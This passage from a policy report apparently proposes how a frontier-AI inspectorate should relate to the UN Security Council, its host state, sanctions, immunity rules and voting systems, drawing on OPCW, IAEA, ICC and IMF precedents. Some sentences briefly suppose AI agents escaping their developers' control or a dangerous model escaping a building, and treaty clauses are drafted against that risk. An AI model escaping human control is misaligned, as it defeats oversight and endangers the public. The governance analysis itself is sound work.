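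The OPCW's members then acted without the Security Council. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign responsibility. Supporters replied that the Convention already gave the Conference the task of overseeing compliance, and that naming a perpetrator is not a punishment. The supporters' reading seems better, since an organisation can hardly verify a ban without asking who broke it.

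In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote. Russia could not veto either step, though both were mild penalties for poisoning civilians.

These cases suggest that a link to the Security Council exposes an organisation to the veto only when its own work depends on the Council's permission. The joint investigation needed the Council to renew its mandate, so one permanent member could end it, whereas the OPCW's own team needed only the votes of OPCW members. Reporting to the Council carries much less risk, because a veto there doesn't take any powers away from the inspectors.

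Sceptics can still point to indirect harms. Governments that do not want to act can send a case to the Security Council, knowing that it will stall, and claim to have done their duty. Board members may also let the likely dispute in the Council influence how they vote on the evidence. The 15 months between the IAEA's finding on Iran and its report could reflect both problems, although the war and continuing diplomacy probably mattered too.

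Frontier AI makes the veto a harder problem than it was in any of these cases. North Korea, Iran and Syria each needed a permanent member to protect them, but the United States and China could use their own vetoes. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. A report about an American or Chinese violation would therefore achieve little beyond publicity. The Council would be more useful against a third country that hosted a hidden data centre, because the United States and China might both want the data centre closed.

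### Clauses for an AI body

An AI body should have a duty to report urgent cases directly to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as the OPCW has. The founding treaty would need to state the duty, and the relationship agreement would provide the channel for reporting. The duty should cover a refusal to admit inspectors, an illegal training run, the theft of a dangerous model and AI agents that have escaped their developer's control. It should also set a deadline rather than refer vaguely to "urgency", because an AI agent can cause damage in hours. For example, the executive council could have 72 hours to decide whether to report a case.

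If the council missed that deadline, the director-general should be able to send the facts without its permission. Governments would object that an official might start an international crisis on weak evidence. The treaty could reduce this risk by limiting the notice to facts inspectors had confirmed, such as a locked door or a measured amount of computing, and letting the council decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

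The confidentiality clause needs to be stricter than the IAEA's. The Security Council's permanent members include the two leading AI powers and their main intelligence rivals, so under a weaker clause a request for information could expose unpatched security flaws or a competitor's model weights. The agreement should let the body send conclusions and supporting measurements but bar it from sending weights or working attack methods.

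A deadlock clause should set its own deadline. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto, but that rule would not have helped with Syria in 2011, when the Security Council did nothing. The founding treaty could require the organisation's own plenary to meet if the Council had not acted within 30 days of a report, whatever the reason.

The plenary could then suspend the violator's vote and its share of any benefits, publish the inspectors' findings, and ask members to stop selling it AI chips. It could also ask the General Assembly to recommend wider measures. Making these decisions by a two-thirds majority would be safer than requiring consensus, which would let the violator veto them.

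For the clearest breaches, the treaty could copy the Iranian procedure and make penalties automatic unless the plenary voted to lift them. A state that kept inspectors out for 30 days, for example, would lose its vote without anyone having to propose the penalty. The drafters should use automatic penalties sparingly, because a large power facing automatic trade penalties might leave the treaty, and penalties that important members ignored would damage the organisation more than having none.

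The inspectors' mandate should not expire or depend on any United Nations resolution. If the Security Council asks the inspectors to do extra work, the relationship agreement should require the Council to settle who will pay before the work begins.

Most of the relationship agreement can be ready before the treaty takes effect. The signatories should ask the General Assembly for a negotiating mandate as soon as they set up a preparatory commission, and authorise the commission to make a temporary agreement with the UN. That agreement could let the commission's staff use UN travel documents and brief UN bodies on what they had learned, but the duty to report violations could begin only once the treaty was in force.

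## The host state and the headquarters agreement

The government of the country where an inspectorate has its offices controls the police outside, the border and the electricity supply, even if the United Nations recognises the inspectorate as independent. The headquarters agreement limits how the government may use this control. Hosts have mostly kept their promises about buildings and papers, but they have been less reliable about admitting people they dislike. Even a friendly host can do little when another country cuts an organisation's staff off from banks and software, as the International Criminal Court's experience since 2025 shows.

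### Choosing a seat

Negotiators can name the seat in the founding treaty or leave the choice to the organisation's first plenary. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Rome Statute name The Hague. The IAEA's members chose Vienna at their first General Conference in October 1957, two years after Austria declared itself permanently neutral.

The World Health Organization sought terms from possible hosts before it chose one. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, written for a 1980 case at the International Court of Justice, the WHO's interim commission drafted an agreement with Swiss officials in September 1946. Switzerland applied the draft to the commission's staff in Geneva while the commission asked other governments for offers and compared Geneva with New York, Paris and the United Kingdom. The WHO's plenary chose Geneva on 2 July 1948 and approved the agreement 15 days later,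 and the Swiss government approved it in August.

A country that wants to host the treaty body has the most reason to offer generous terms before the vote. In 2012 six countries competed to host the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and South Korea won after offering free offices and money towards running costs. The negotiators of an AI treaty could ask each candidate to agree on a full draft of the headquarters agreement, including its terms on computers and electricity, before the vote.

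### From a draft to national law

Article 3 of the Rome Statute names The Hague as the International Criminal Court's seat and lets the Court sit elsewhere when it considers this desirable. It also requires a headquarters agreement. As with the relationship agreement, the Assembly of States Parties approves it and the Court's President concludes it. The Court worked for more than five and a half years before the headquarters agreement took effect.

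| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 July 1998 | Negotiators adopt the Rome Statute, which names The Hague |
| 1 July 2002 | The Statute takes effect |
| September 2002 | The Assembly adopts basic principles for the headquarters agreement |
| 19 November 2002 | The Court and the Netherlands conclude an interim agreement |
| January 2003 | The two teams start work on the permanent agreement |
| 1 December 2006 | The Assembly approves the text |
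| 7 June 2007 | The Court and the Netherlands sign it |
| 20 December 2007 | The Dutch parliament approves it |
| 1 March 2008 | It takes effect |

For the first four and a half months, the Court had to rely on the Rome Statute itself, which grants the immunities "necessary" for its work. The interim agreement then gave it more detailed protection. According to Tractatenblad's *Notawisseling houdende een interimverdrag* (2002), an entry in the Dutch treaty series, the Dutch foreign ministry proposed applying the headquarters agreement of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with additions for victims and their lawyers. The Court accepted the same day, and the agreement took effect at once without a vote in parliament. The Court's Director of Common Services signed the reply because the Court had no judges yet, and therefore no President.

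This protection would have been easy to withdraw. The interim agreement ran for six months and then from year to year, and either side could end it by giving a month's notice before a term expired. The Netherlands never did, but a host under pressure over an AI inspection could end such an agreement the same way without breaching it. In 2012 the Dutch used safer wording for the body that took over the UN tribunals' remaining work, applying the old agreement until a permanent one took effect, according to Tractatenblad. Parliament approved the permanent agreement only in December 2015, as Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 december 2015* (2015) shows.

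The Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the draft headquarters agreement* (2006) attributes the delay in concluding the Court's agreement to complicated issues and each side's need to consult internally, although the teams met every week or two. The agreement also had to cover witnesses, victims and prisoners, which few headquarters agreements do. But the Court's preparatory commission had written only a list of principles, whereas the OPCW's had negotiated a full agreement before its treaty took effect. A preparatory commission for an AI treaty body should also negotiate the full agreement before the treaty takes effect.

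The Assembly had also wanted the Netherlands to apply the agreement provisionally while parliament considered it. The Dutch government declined because doing so would pre-empt parliament's decision. Instead, it offered to apply the terms, if needed, as far as existing law allowed.

The Netherlands has headquarters agreements with about thirty organisations. Most of them need no parliamentary approval because a 1947 law already lets the government grant other organisations immunities like the UN's, as Verhagen (2007), then foreign minister, explained to parliament in *Zetelverdrag tussen het Internationaal Strafhof en het Gastland*. The International Criminal Court's agreement was an exception because members of parliament had asked in 2001 to approve it and some of its provisions went beyond the 1947 law.

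Even then, parliament did not have to debate it. Either chamber, or a group of 15 senators or 30 members of the lower house, had until 19 December 2007 to demand an express vote. Evidently nobody did, because Tractatenblad's *Zetelverdrag tussen het Internationaal Strafhof en het Gastland* (2008) dates the approval to the next day.

An AI body's agreement might need new legislation for a similar reason, since laws written for ordinary offices are unlikely to cover AI models or a large data centre. Candidate host states should say in advance which laws they would have to change. The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States needed action by both Congress and the General Assembly. The two sides signed it on 26 June 1947, the Assembly approved it on 31 October, and an exchange of notes brought it into effect on 21 November (United Nations, 1947).

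### What hosts promise

| | UN and United States | IAEA and Austria | OPCW and Netherlands | ICC and Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | November 1947 | March 1958 | June 1997 | March 2008 |
| Who can let officials into the building | Secretary-General | Director General | Director-General | Registrar |
| Visas for delegates | Free and prompt | Free and prompt | Free and prompt | Free and prompt, but the host may set security conditions |
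| Disputes with the host | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |
| Moving the seat | Only if the UN decides | Only if the IAEA decides | The Convention names The Hague | The Rome Statute names The Hague |

The host's law still applies inside the building, except where the agreement says otherwise. The UN's agreement with the United States (United Nations, 1947) lets it make its own rules for the premises, which override conflicting American law. If the two sides disagree about whether a rule is valid, the rule applies until arbitrators decide. The International Criminal Court has the same right in The Hague. This right would be useful to an AI body, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon might break the host's criminal law.

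Dutch officials may presume they have permission to enter the OPCW's premises for fire protection. At the Court, they may also presume it in other emergencies, and they need only reasonable cause to believe that one exists. An AI body would have to define an emergency more narrowly, or a host could use a suspected cyber incident as a reason to enter its computer room.

The Court's archives are inviolable "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The Netherlands may not censor its messages, and the Court may use codes, couriers and sealed bags. These terms bind only the Netherlands, so they do not protect a copy on a server in another country unless that country has made a similar promise.

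The Court pays no direct taxes on its official work and no Dutch energy tax, which would be a substantial saving for a body with a data centre. Its staff pay no Dutch income tax on their salaries, even if they are Dutch. American staff at the UN, by contrast, pay US income tax, and the UN refunds it. Partners of the Court's staff may also work in the Netherlands, which the Assembly's report predicted would help with recruitment. An AI body would need such terms to compete with technology companies for specialists.

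The Court asked to be treated as well as any other organisation in the Netherlands. The foreign minister at the time said it would be, except that it would not get a staff shop or some older tax breaks on items such as cars and petrol. The agreement also entitles the Court to any better terms the Netherlands later gives another organisation. An AI body should ask for the same clause, because nobody can predict what equipment it will need in twenty years.

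### Protecting the OPCW from hackers

A host state also has to protect the organization from outsiders. The United States promised the UN "due diligence" in preventing intrusions and disturbances. The Netherlands promised the Court more, including "all effective and adequate measures" for its security.

In April 2018 the Dutch had to protect the OPCW from one of its own members, Russia. Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who had parked a hired car next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The officers had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them instead of prosecuting them. Russia denied any wrongdoing.

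The ban on entering the building did not protect the OPCW, because the officers could attack its network from the car park. The Dutch intelligence service, with British help, was capable enough to stop them. An AI body that held details of unpatched security flaws would be an even more attractive target, and a small host might not be able to protect it.

A host with a strong intelligence service can also use it to spy on the organisation. A headquarters agreement can forbid this, but the organisation would probably never find out if the host broke the rule. Other states can spy on it too. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had listened to phone calls by Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA in Vienna. An AI body should therefore assume that both its host and its members will try to read its messages, and keep its most sensitive work off outside networks.

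### The Palestinian mission in New York

The United States and the UN came into dispute over their headquarters agreement after Congress made it illegal in 1987 for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the country. The PLO had been an observer at the General Assembly since 1974 and had a mission in New York. The UN considered that closing the mission would break the agreement and asked for arbitration. The US government refused to take part, and in March 1988 the attorney general ordered the mission to close.

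Section 21 of the agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators if negotiation fails. The United States argued that arbitration would serve no purpose while its own courts were considering the case. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. On 26 April 1988 the judges answered unanimously that it did, because a state cannot use its own law to escape a treaty. Quimbee's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* summarizes the case.

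The arbitration never took place. In June a federal judge in New York ruled that Congress had not clearly intended to override the headquarters agreement, so the new law did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. The result was good for the UN, but it depended on a US court's interpretation of the law. If Congress had stated that the law applied despite the headquarters agreement, the judge would probably have had to close the mission.

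Arbitration can be slow even when both sides cooperate. Under the Court's agreement with the Netherlands, a party must wait three months after a written request before it can go to arbitration. Each side then appoints one arbitrator, and delays over the second appointment and the choice of a chairman can add two months each, so the tribunal might not exist for seven months. That is acceptable for a tax dispute, but too long if the host has disconnected an AI body's data centre. The AI body and its host could instead appoint an emergency arbitrator when they sign their agreement, with power to order the host to restore services within 72 hours.

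### Visas

The UN's headquarters agreement bars American authorities from obstructing delegates' travel, whatever the relations between their governments and Washington. The United States must give delegates visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible". The negotiators found delegates' right to live in the country harder to settle and compromised after long talks, according to a 1947 UN report. A delegate who abuses that right in activities outside official work can be expelled under American law.

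When Congress authorised the headquarters agreement, it declared that nothing in the agreement would weaken the United States' right to protect its security. By 1953 the United States was claiming that it could, on security grounds, keep individuals from reaching the UN. *Status of Headquarters* (1953), a memo by the UN's legal department, prepared Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to raise the matter with President Eisenhower. Another passage in the same file warns that accepting this claim would let the United States revoke any of the UN's rights in the same way.

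The two sides never settled the argument. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the PLO, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2014 the United States refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for ambassador to the UN, and Iran eventually sent someone else. In 2025 it kept out Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, who addressed the General Assembly by video.

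Speakers denied US visas have still addressed the UN General Assembly, by video or at a session moved to Geneva, but such workarounds would be harder for an inspectorate. Members of its council may have to read secret evidence in a secure room, and a host that excluded one country's delegate could affect a close vote. The founding treaty could therefore provide that the council meets elsewhere if the host has not issued a delegate's visa within a set time, such as ten days.

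The Netherlands gives the Court a clearer promise. Verhagen told parliament that the country may not refuse entry to anyone with a role in the Court's work. It may set conditions on security grounds, such as limits on movement. It can refuse some other visitors, including a prisoner's relatives, but only after consulting the Court. An AI body should ask for the same duty to admit delegates and inspectors, and should ensure that no condition can keep them from a meeting.

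### Moving an office out of Egypt

An organisation may want to leave its host state, or its members may want to move it to punish the host. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab governments wanted to move the WHO's regional office from Alexandria to Jordan. The WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt required the two sides to consult before revising it and, if talks failed, allowed either to end it with two years' notice. The United States and others doubted that the WHO could simply leave, and the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

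In December 1980 the judges avoided saying whether the notice clause applied to a move. They found that, either way, an organisation and its host must consult in good faith, negotiate the terms of the move and allow a reasonable time for it. The office stayed in Alexandria until 2001, when it moved to Cairo.

Oda agreed that any transfer should be orderly, but thought the 1951 agreement had nothing to do with it. The agreement covered the office's legal status, and the WHO had chosen the office's location separately. The agreement's notice clause came from the WHO's agreement with Switzerland, which had copied it from a 1946 agreement between Switzerland and the International Labour Organization. The 1946 negotiators had not been discussing a move, and the clause caused a dispute 34 years later because nobody had asked what it meant for relocation. Drafters of headquarters agreements still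 copy old clauses.

The UN's agreement with the United States is better on this point. Only the UN can decide to move its seat, and the agreement then stays in force as long as an orderly departure requires. If the United States took over the UN's land and buildings, it would have to pay fair value for them. The International Criminal Court's agreement can end only by mutual consent, which protects the Court from eviction, but the Court could not permanently move its seat without amending the Rome Statute. An AI treaty should leave the seat out of the main text or let the plenary change the seat by a two-thirds vote.

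### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. The Court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, and had earlier investigated American troops in Afghanistan. The United States does not accept that the Court can try citizens of countries that have not joined it.

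By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane. The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and cut them off from its financial system. Almost every international bank has close ties to that system, according to The Standard's *US sanctions ICC president, senior trial lawyer in latest attack on court*, so sanctioned officials can also lose accounts and cards outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa stopped responding to her, AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* reports.

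On 9 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself, while three of its judges were suing to overturn the measures against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026) reported that the new sanctions threatened to cripple the Court's operations. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) describes them as a six-month ultimatum to the Court and its supporters, expiring in April 2027.

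The Netherlands has opposed the sanctions and does not seem to have broken its agreement with the Court. The agreement lets the Court hold accounts in any currency and transfer money without Dutch controls. But it does not oblige a private Dutch bank to keep the Court as a customer, and a bank would probably drop the Court if keeping it meant losing access to dollars.

The European Union's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. In 2018 the EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared American penalties more than European ones. The statute may help a sanctioned organisation in court, but companies may still refuse to process its payroll.

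Sanctions can also disrupt access to software. News reports in May 2025 said that Karim Khan, then the Court's chief prosecutor, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole. Later that year the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. An AI body would find it much harder to replace American suppliers, because it would also need advanced chips and the software that runs them, and American companies provide most of both.

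The organisation could take some precautions. It could hold its accounts at the host's central bank, keep several months' running costs there, and have the bank pay its staff in local currency. It could also buy software that runs on its own machines without a supplier's permission. These measures would keep an office open for a while, but they would not replace broken chips or get a sanctioned inspector into the United States.

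A promise from the United States itself would be better. The Court could not obtain one because the United States never joined, but a frontier AI treaty would achieve little without American membership. Its founding text could forbid members to sanction the organisation, its staff or its suppliers for their official work. Congress would have to pass a law to allow inspections in the United States anyway, and the same law could exempt the organisation from the president's sanctions powers. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but that would be slower and more public than signing an executive order.

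### Immunity and people with a grievance

An organisation needs immunity because a hostile government could otherwise tie it up in lawsuits. But immunity also blocks genuine claims, such as those of an unpaid contractor or a company whose secrets an inspector has leaked. Courts have tried to limit this harm in two ways.

When an international organisation claims immunity from a lawsuit, European judges ask whether the claimant can seek a remedy elsewhere. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were computer programmers whom outside firms had supplied to the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When their work ended, they asked the German courts to recognise them as agency employees, but the courts upheld the agency's immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had not violated their right to a hearing. An important consideration was whether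 they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and the agency had an independent appeals board.

The test has limits. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in Bosnia, although they had no other way to bring a claim against it. The court treated peacekeeping under the Security Council as a special case. An AI inspectorate might claim the same exception for its own security work, but providing a proper complaints procedure would be safer.

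American courts consider the kind of activity involved when deciding whether an international organisation is immune from a lawsuit. Fishermen and farmers in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, over a coal-fired power station for which it had lent $450 million. They said the power station had polluted their land and water. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that a 1945 American law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can generally be sued over commercial activity connected with the United States.

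The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts found that the exception did not apply to a case that was essentially about events in India. Under the ruling, organisations can also have wider immunity if their founding treaties grant it and the United States has accepted those terms.

Under the *Jam* rule, an American cloud company could probably sue an AI body over an unpaid bill. A developer that wanted to block an inspection report would have a weaker case, because inspecting a company under a treaty is hardly commercial. The founding treaty should remove any doubt by giving inspections and findings full immunity everywhere. The body could then accept compulsory arbitration for contracts and for damage that its staff cause, with insurance to pay the awards. Staff could take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears cases from the IAEA and the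 OPCW.

The Court's agreement with the Netherlands requires the Court to arrange ways of settling contract disputes and claims against officials who have immunity. But it does not specify what those arrangements must be, or what happens if the Court fails to make them. An AI body should have its arbitration rules ready before it opens, since a developer that can recover its losses has less reason to resist inspection.

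### A seat near the developers or far away

Most of the leading American developers are in or near San Francisco. An inspectorate there could recruit experienced engineers and reach several companies within an hour. But it would depend on the United States, the government with the most to lose from its findings. The United States could delay visas for Chinese inspectors, and American courts could order local suppliers to hand over the body's data.

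A seat in China would create the same problems in reverse. Shanghai will host the new World AI Cooperation Organization, but these problems matter less for that body because it does not inspect anyone. Either country would be a poor host for an inspectorate, and each would probably reject the other as host.

Distance from frontier developers is a small disadvantage by comparison. The IAEA is based in Vienna but has regional safeguards offices in Toronto and Tokyo, close to large nuclear industries. An AI body could put its headquarters in a country without frontier developers and open small offices in the United States and China on equal terms. These offices would handle visits and keep little data. If one host closed its office, the organisation could continue working elsewhere.

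A country without frontier developers is not necessarily neutral, since it may want American data centres, Chinese investment or protection from one of the two. The Netherlands has no leading frontier developer, but it makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the United States has pressed it for years to restrict their sale to China. Switzerland and Austria have long hosted international organisations and belong to no military alliance, although Switzerland has large financial ties to the United States. A seat in Nairobi, which already hosts the UN Environment Programme, would give developing countries a stronger stake in the organisation, but specialised staff and equipment would be scarcer there.

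On balance, the best host would be a country with no frontier developer, a capable security service and a record of admitting unpopular delegates. Its headquarters agreement would still need to cover equipment that the drafters of older agreements never considered.

### Clauses on computing, data and a second site

The agreement with the Court exempts its official imports and exports from Dutch restrictions and gives it the same priority as essential government bodies if utilities fail. An AI body could extend these terms to its computers:

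> The host state shall let the organisation import, own, move and run any computing equipment it needs for its work, without licences or taxes. The host state shall supply enough electricity and network capacity for that equipment and give the organisation the same priority as hospitals in any shortage.

The host state can waive only its own rules, so American export controls could still stop a shipment of chips. The founding treaty should therefore also oblige exporting members to approve sales to the organisation. In return, members would need to know that the organisation was not training powerful models itself. The treaty's limits on computing should apply to the organisation's own machines, and auditors from several countries should check the machines' records.

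Data on rented servers needs a separate rule. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. A Dutch or Swiss promise would not cancel such an order. The agreement could say:

> The organisation's data is part of its archives wherever it is and whoever stores it. If anyone uses the host state's law to demand that data from a supplier, the host state shall stop the demand and tell the organisation at once.

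The organisation should also encrypt the data before it leaves the building and keep the only keys. A supplier could then hand over nothing useful, even if a foreign court ordered it to. Encryption protects the data less when a rented computer has to process it, so the most sensitive work should stay on the organisation's own machines.

Model files are the most dangerous things an AI body might hold. Inspectors could avoid most of the risk by testing models at the developers' sites, but they might sometimes need to keep a copy, for example as evidence after a serious accident. The host would reasonably want some protection too, because a dangerous model might escape from a building that its police could not enter. A clause could balance these interests:

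> The host state shall not seize, copy, examine or use any model in the organisation's care. The organisation shall keep such models on machines with no outside connection. If a model threatens people outside the premises, the host state may cut the organisation's network connections for up to 24 hours, but it may not enter without consent.

The organisation could ask the emergency arbitrator to end a disconnection early. Firefighters would keep their usual right to presume consent to enter during a fire, but they could touch the computers only to put the fire out.

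A second site would let the organisation carry on if its host turned against it, or if an attack destroyed its records. Estonia offers a useful precedent. Since 2017 it has had an agreement with Luxembourg for a "data embassy", a set of servers in a Luxembourg data centre that hold copies of important Estonian government records. Luxembourg may not enter the space or seize the data without Estonia's permission. The UN has likewise extended its New York headquarters district to other premises through supplemental agreements, one of which the United Nations made to give additional offices the same protection. An AI body would need this across a border:

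> The organisation may keep copies of its records, and enough equipment to continue its work, in a second state. The host state shall let staff, data and equipment move there at any time, and its promises shall remain in force until the move is complete.

The second state should not rely on the same power grid, cloud supplier or great power as the first. It would have to sign its own agreement before the organisation opened, because there would be little time to negotiate during a dispute. Staff should work from the second site for a week or two each year. The General Assembly was able to move its debate to Geneva at short notice in 1988 because the UN already had meeting halls, interpreters and legal protection there.

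## Voting, the head of the secretariat and money

Member states can put pressure on an inspectorate by outvoting its supporters, dismissing its director-general or stopping their contributions. Governments have done all three to existing organisations, and the rules on voting, appointments and money affected how much damage they did.

### Three ways to share power

The IAEA reserves seats on its council, the Board of Governors, for states that lead in nuclear technology. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board chooses the ten most advanced member states, then adds the leading state from each region that has none among the ten. The General Conference elects another 22 states, mostly by region. The Board now has 35 members, 13 of them chosen for their technology. An elected state serves for two years and cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat, but the Board can choose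 the same leading states every year.

Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Setting the amount of the budget needs a two-thirds majority. At least two-thirds of the Board must be present.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council by region, and some of each region's seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Western Europe and its associated states have ten seats, five of them for large producers. Asia has nine, with four for large producers, and Africa has nine, with three. Latin America and the Caribbean have seven, with three for large producers, and Eastern Europe has five, with one. The last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean.

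The industrial seats are customary, not guaranteed. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists the United States and China as members for the year to May 2025, but not Russia, which lost an election for an Eastern European seat in November 2023.

The Council usually decides by consensus. A vote on a matter of substance needs the support of two-thirds of all members, which is 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA Board's vote in September 2026 to report Iran passed under the IAEA's rule but would have failed under the OPCW's, because it had 23 supporters and two-thirds of the Board's 35 members would have required 24.

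The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. Each member's quota sets its compulsory contribution and most of its voting power. Under the IMF's founding treaty, members share 5.502% of the votes equally and receive the rest in proportion to their quotas. Split among the IMF's 191 members, the equal share gives each country about 0.03% of the total. The United States has 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service, and China has 6.08%, according to The Express Tribune's *IMF agrees funding boost, extra Africa board seat*.

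A board of 25 directors runs the IMF from day to day. Some directors represent one country, while others represent a group and must cast all the group's votes the same way. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast. Some decisions need 70% of all votes, and the most important need 85%, which the United States can block alone because it holds more than 15%. In 2008 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office calculated that a fifth of the members could have formed an ordinary majority.

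A large voter can also have more influence than its share of the votes suggests, because its support more often turns a minority into a majority. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech that found this for the United States. Leech also found that this advantage falls steeply as the required majority rises, since more members can then block a decision, and that the 85% rule makes it much harder for the IMF to make decisions.

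Weighted votes also go out of date. China produced 17.7% of the world's output in 2024, nearly three times its share of IMF votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Even when the IMF's members agreed in 2023 to a quota increase that left their voting shares unchanged, they were still consenting to it in May 2026, when the board extended the deadline by another six months, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A country's position in AI could change much faster than that.

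### One decision under three rules

Suppose a frontier AI organisation proposes requiring every developer to report serious accidents within 72 hours. The United States and China vote against, and every other voting member votes in favour.

| | IAEA rule | OPCW rule | IMF rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 35, one per state | 41, one per state | Weighted by quota |
| Needed to pass | A majority of votes for and against | 28 votes | A majority of votes cast, or 70% or 85% of all votes |
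| Result | Passes, 33 to 2 | Passes, 39 to 2 | About 77% in favour, so it fails only if it needs 85% |
| Extra support the two need to block it | 16 more votes against, if everyone votes | 12 states that abstain or vote against | About 27% of the votes for an ordinary decision, just over 7% if it needs 70%, none if it needs 85% |

The OPCW's rule makes quiet pressure more effective. A government that depends on American chips or Chinese loans may not want to vote openly against an accident-reporting rule, but it could abstain, and 12 abstentions would be enough to block it. Under the IAEA's rule, the proposal would pass 21 to two despite the same 12 abstentions.

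The IMF result depends on using economic weights. An AI organisation that weighted votes by computing power would probably give the United States more than half of them. The United States could then defeat the proposal and pass most others without anyone else's support. Few countries would have a reason to join.

Reserving seats for the ten countries "most advanced" in AI would avoid this, but the outgoing council would have to decide which countries those were. The United States and China are easy choices. The other eight might be far behind them and close to one another, so the council could favour its members' allies. The treaty should specify a published measure, such as computing power in operation, and have technical staff apply it every two years.

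A double majority might suit an AI council better than any of the three rules. When the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, holds a formal vote, a proposal needs the support of 60% of participants and of donors providing 60% of contributions. If an AI organisation used the UN's scale of contributions, the United States and China would together provide about 42%. Neither could block the accident-reporting rule alone, but they could block it together, because the other members would provide only 58% of contributions.

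That is a serious concession, since both governments might want to protect their companies. But a rule that both refused to apply would not affect the leading developers anyway. The double majority should be required only for new duties that apply to all members. A state accused of a violation should have no vote on its own case, and one or two governments should not be able to block decisions on inspections.

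The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty requires only a simple majority for most decisions of its 15-member council. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could pass a decision. This makes deadlock unlikely, but it would let a small group impose rules that the United States or China might ignore.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer proposes giving companies, researchers and civil society equal representation with states. States could veto basic standards but not their technical enforcement, and companies could not define the categories of risk alone. To reduce the risk that powerful states or companies capture the body, Bayer also proposes rotating seats, public comment and rights of appeal. Developers have information that governments need, but they can supply it without voting on their own regulation.

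### Choosing a director-general

A director-general hires the staff and oversees their reports, so governments care a lot about who gets the job. Governments normally nominate the candidates, and council members then hold informal polls or secret ballots until one candidate has enough support.

| | Who appoints | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Four years, renewable once | No procedure in the Convention |
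| IAEA | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | Four years, with no limit on renewals | No procedure in the statute |
| IMF | The Executive Board | Five years in practice | Whenever the Executive Board decides |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | The Executive Council, by two-thirds | Four years, renewable once | The Executive Council, by two-thirds |

Informal bargains can matter more than written rules. By custom, the head of the IMF is a European and the first deputy is an American. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IMF created another deputy's post in 2011, and a Chinese citizen has usually held it. The IMF's members supported an open and merit-based choice of its head in principles published in April (IMF, 2026), but unwritten bargains can continue despite such promises. An AI treaty could require an independent panel to publish a shortlist of at least three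 candidates from different regions, and bar the council from appointing anyone else.

The possibility of a second term also gives governments influence, because a director-general who wants one has a reason not to offend large members in the last year of the first. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, but members would have to keep a poor director-general for longer unless the treaty also included a fair way to dismiss one.

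Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW may not take instructions from governments, and IMF staff owe their duty "entirely to the Fund". A government may still send evidence, complain about an inspection or argue that a draft report is wrong, but it may not tell the director-general whom to hire or what to leave out of a report. The clauses that set these rules contain no penalty for a government that applies improper pressure.

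### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the Conference renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. Less than two years later, the United States set out to remove him. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff complaints, gives a detailed account in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003.

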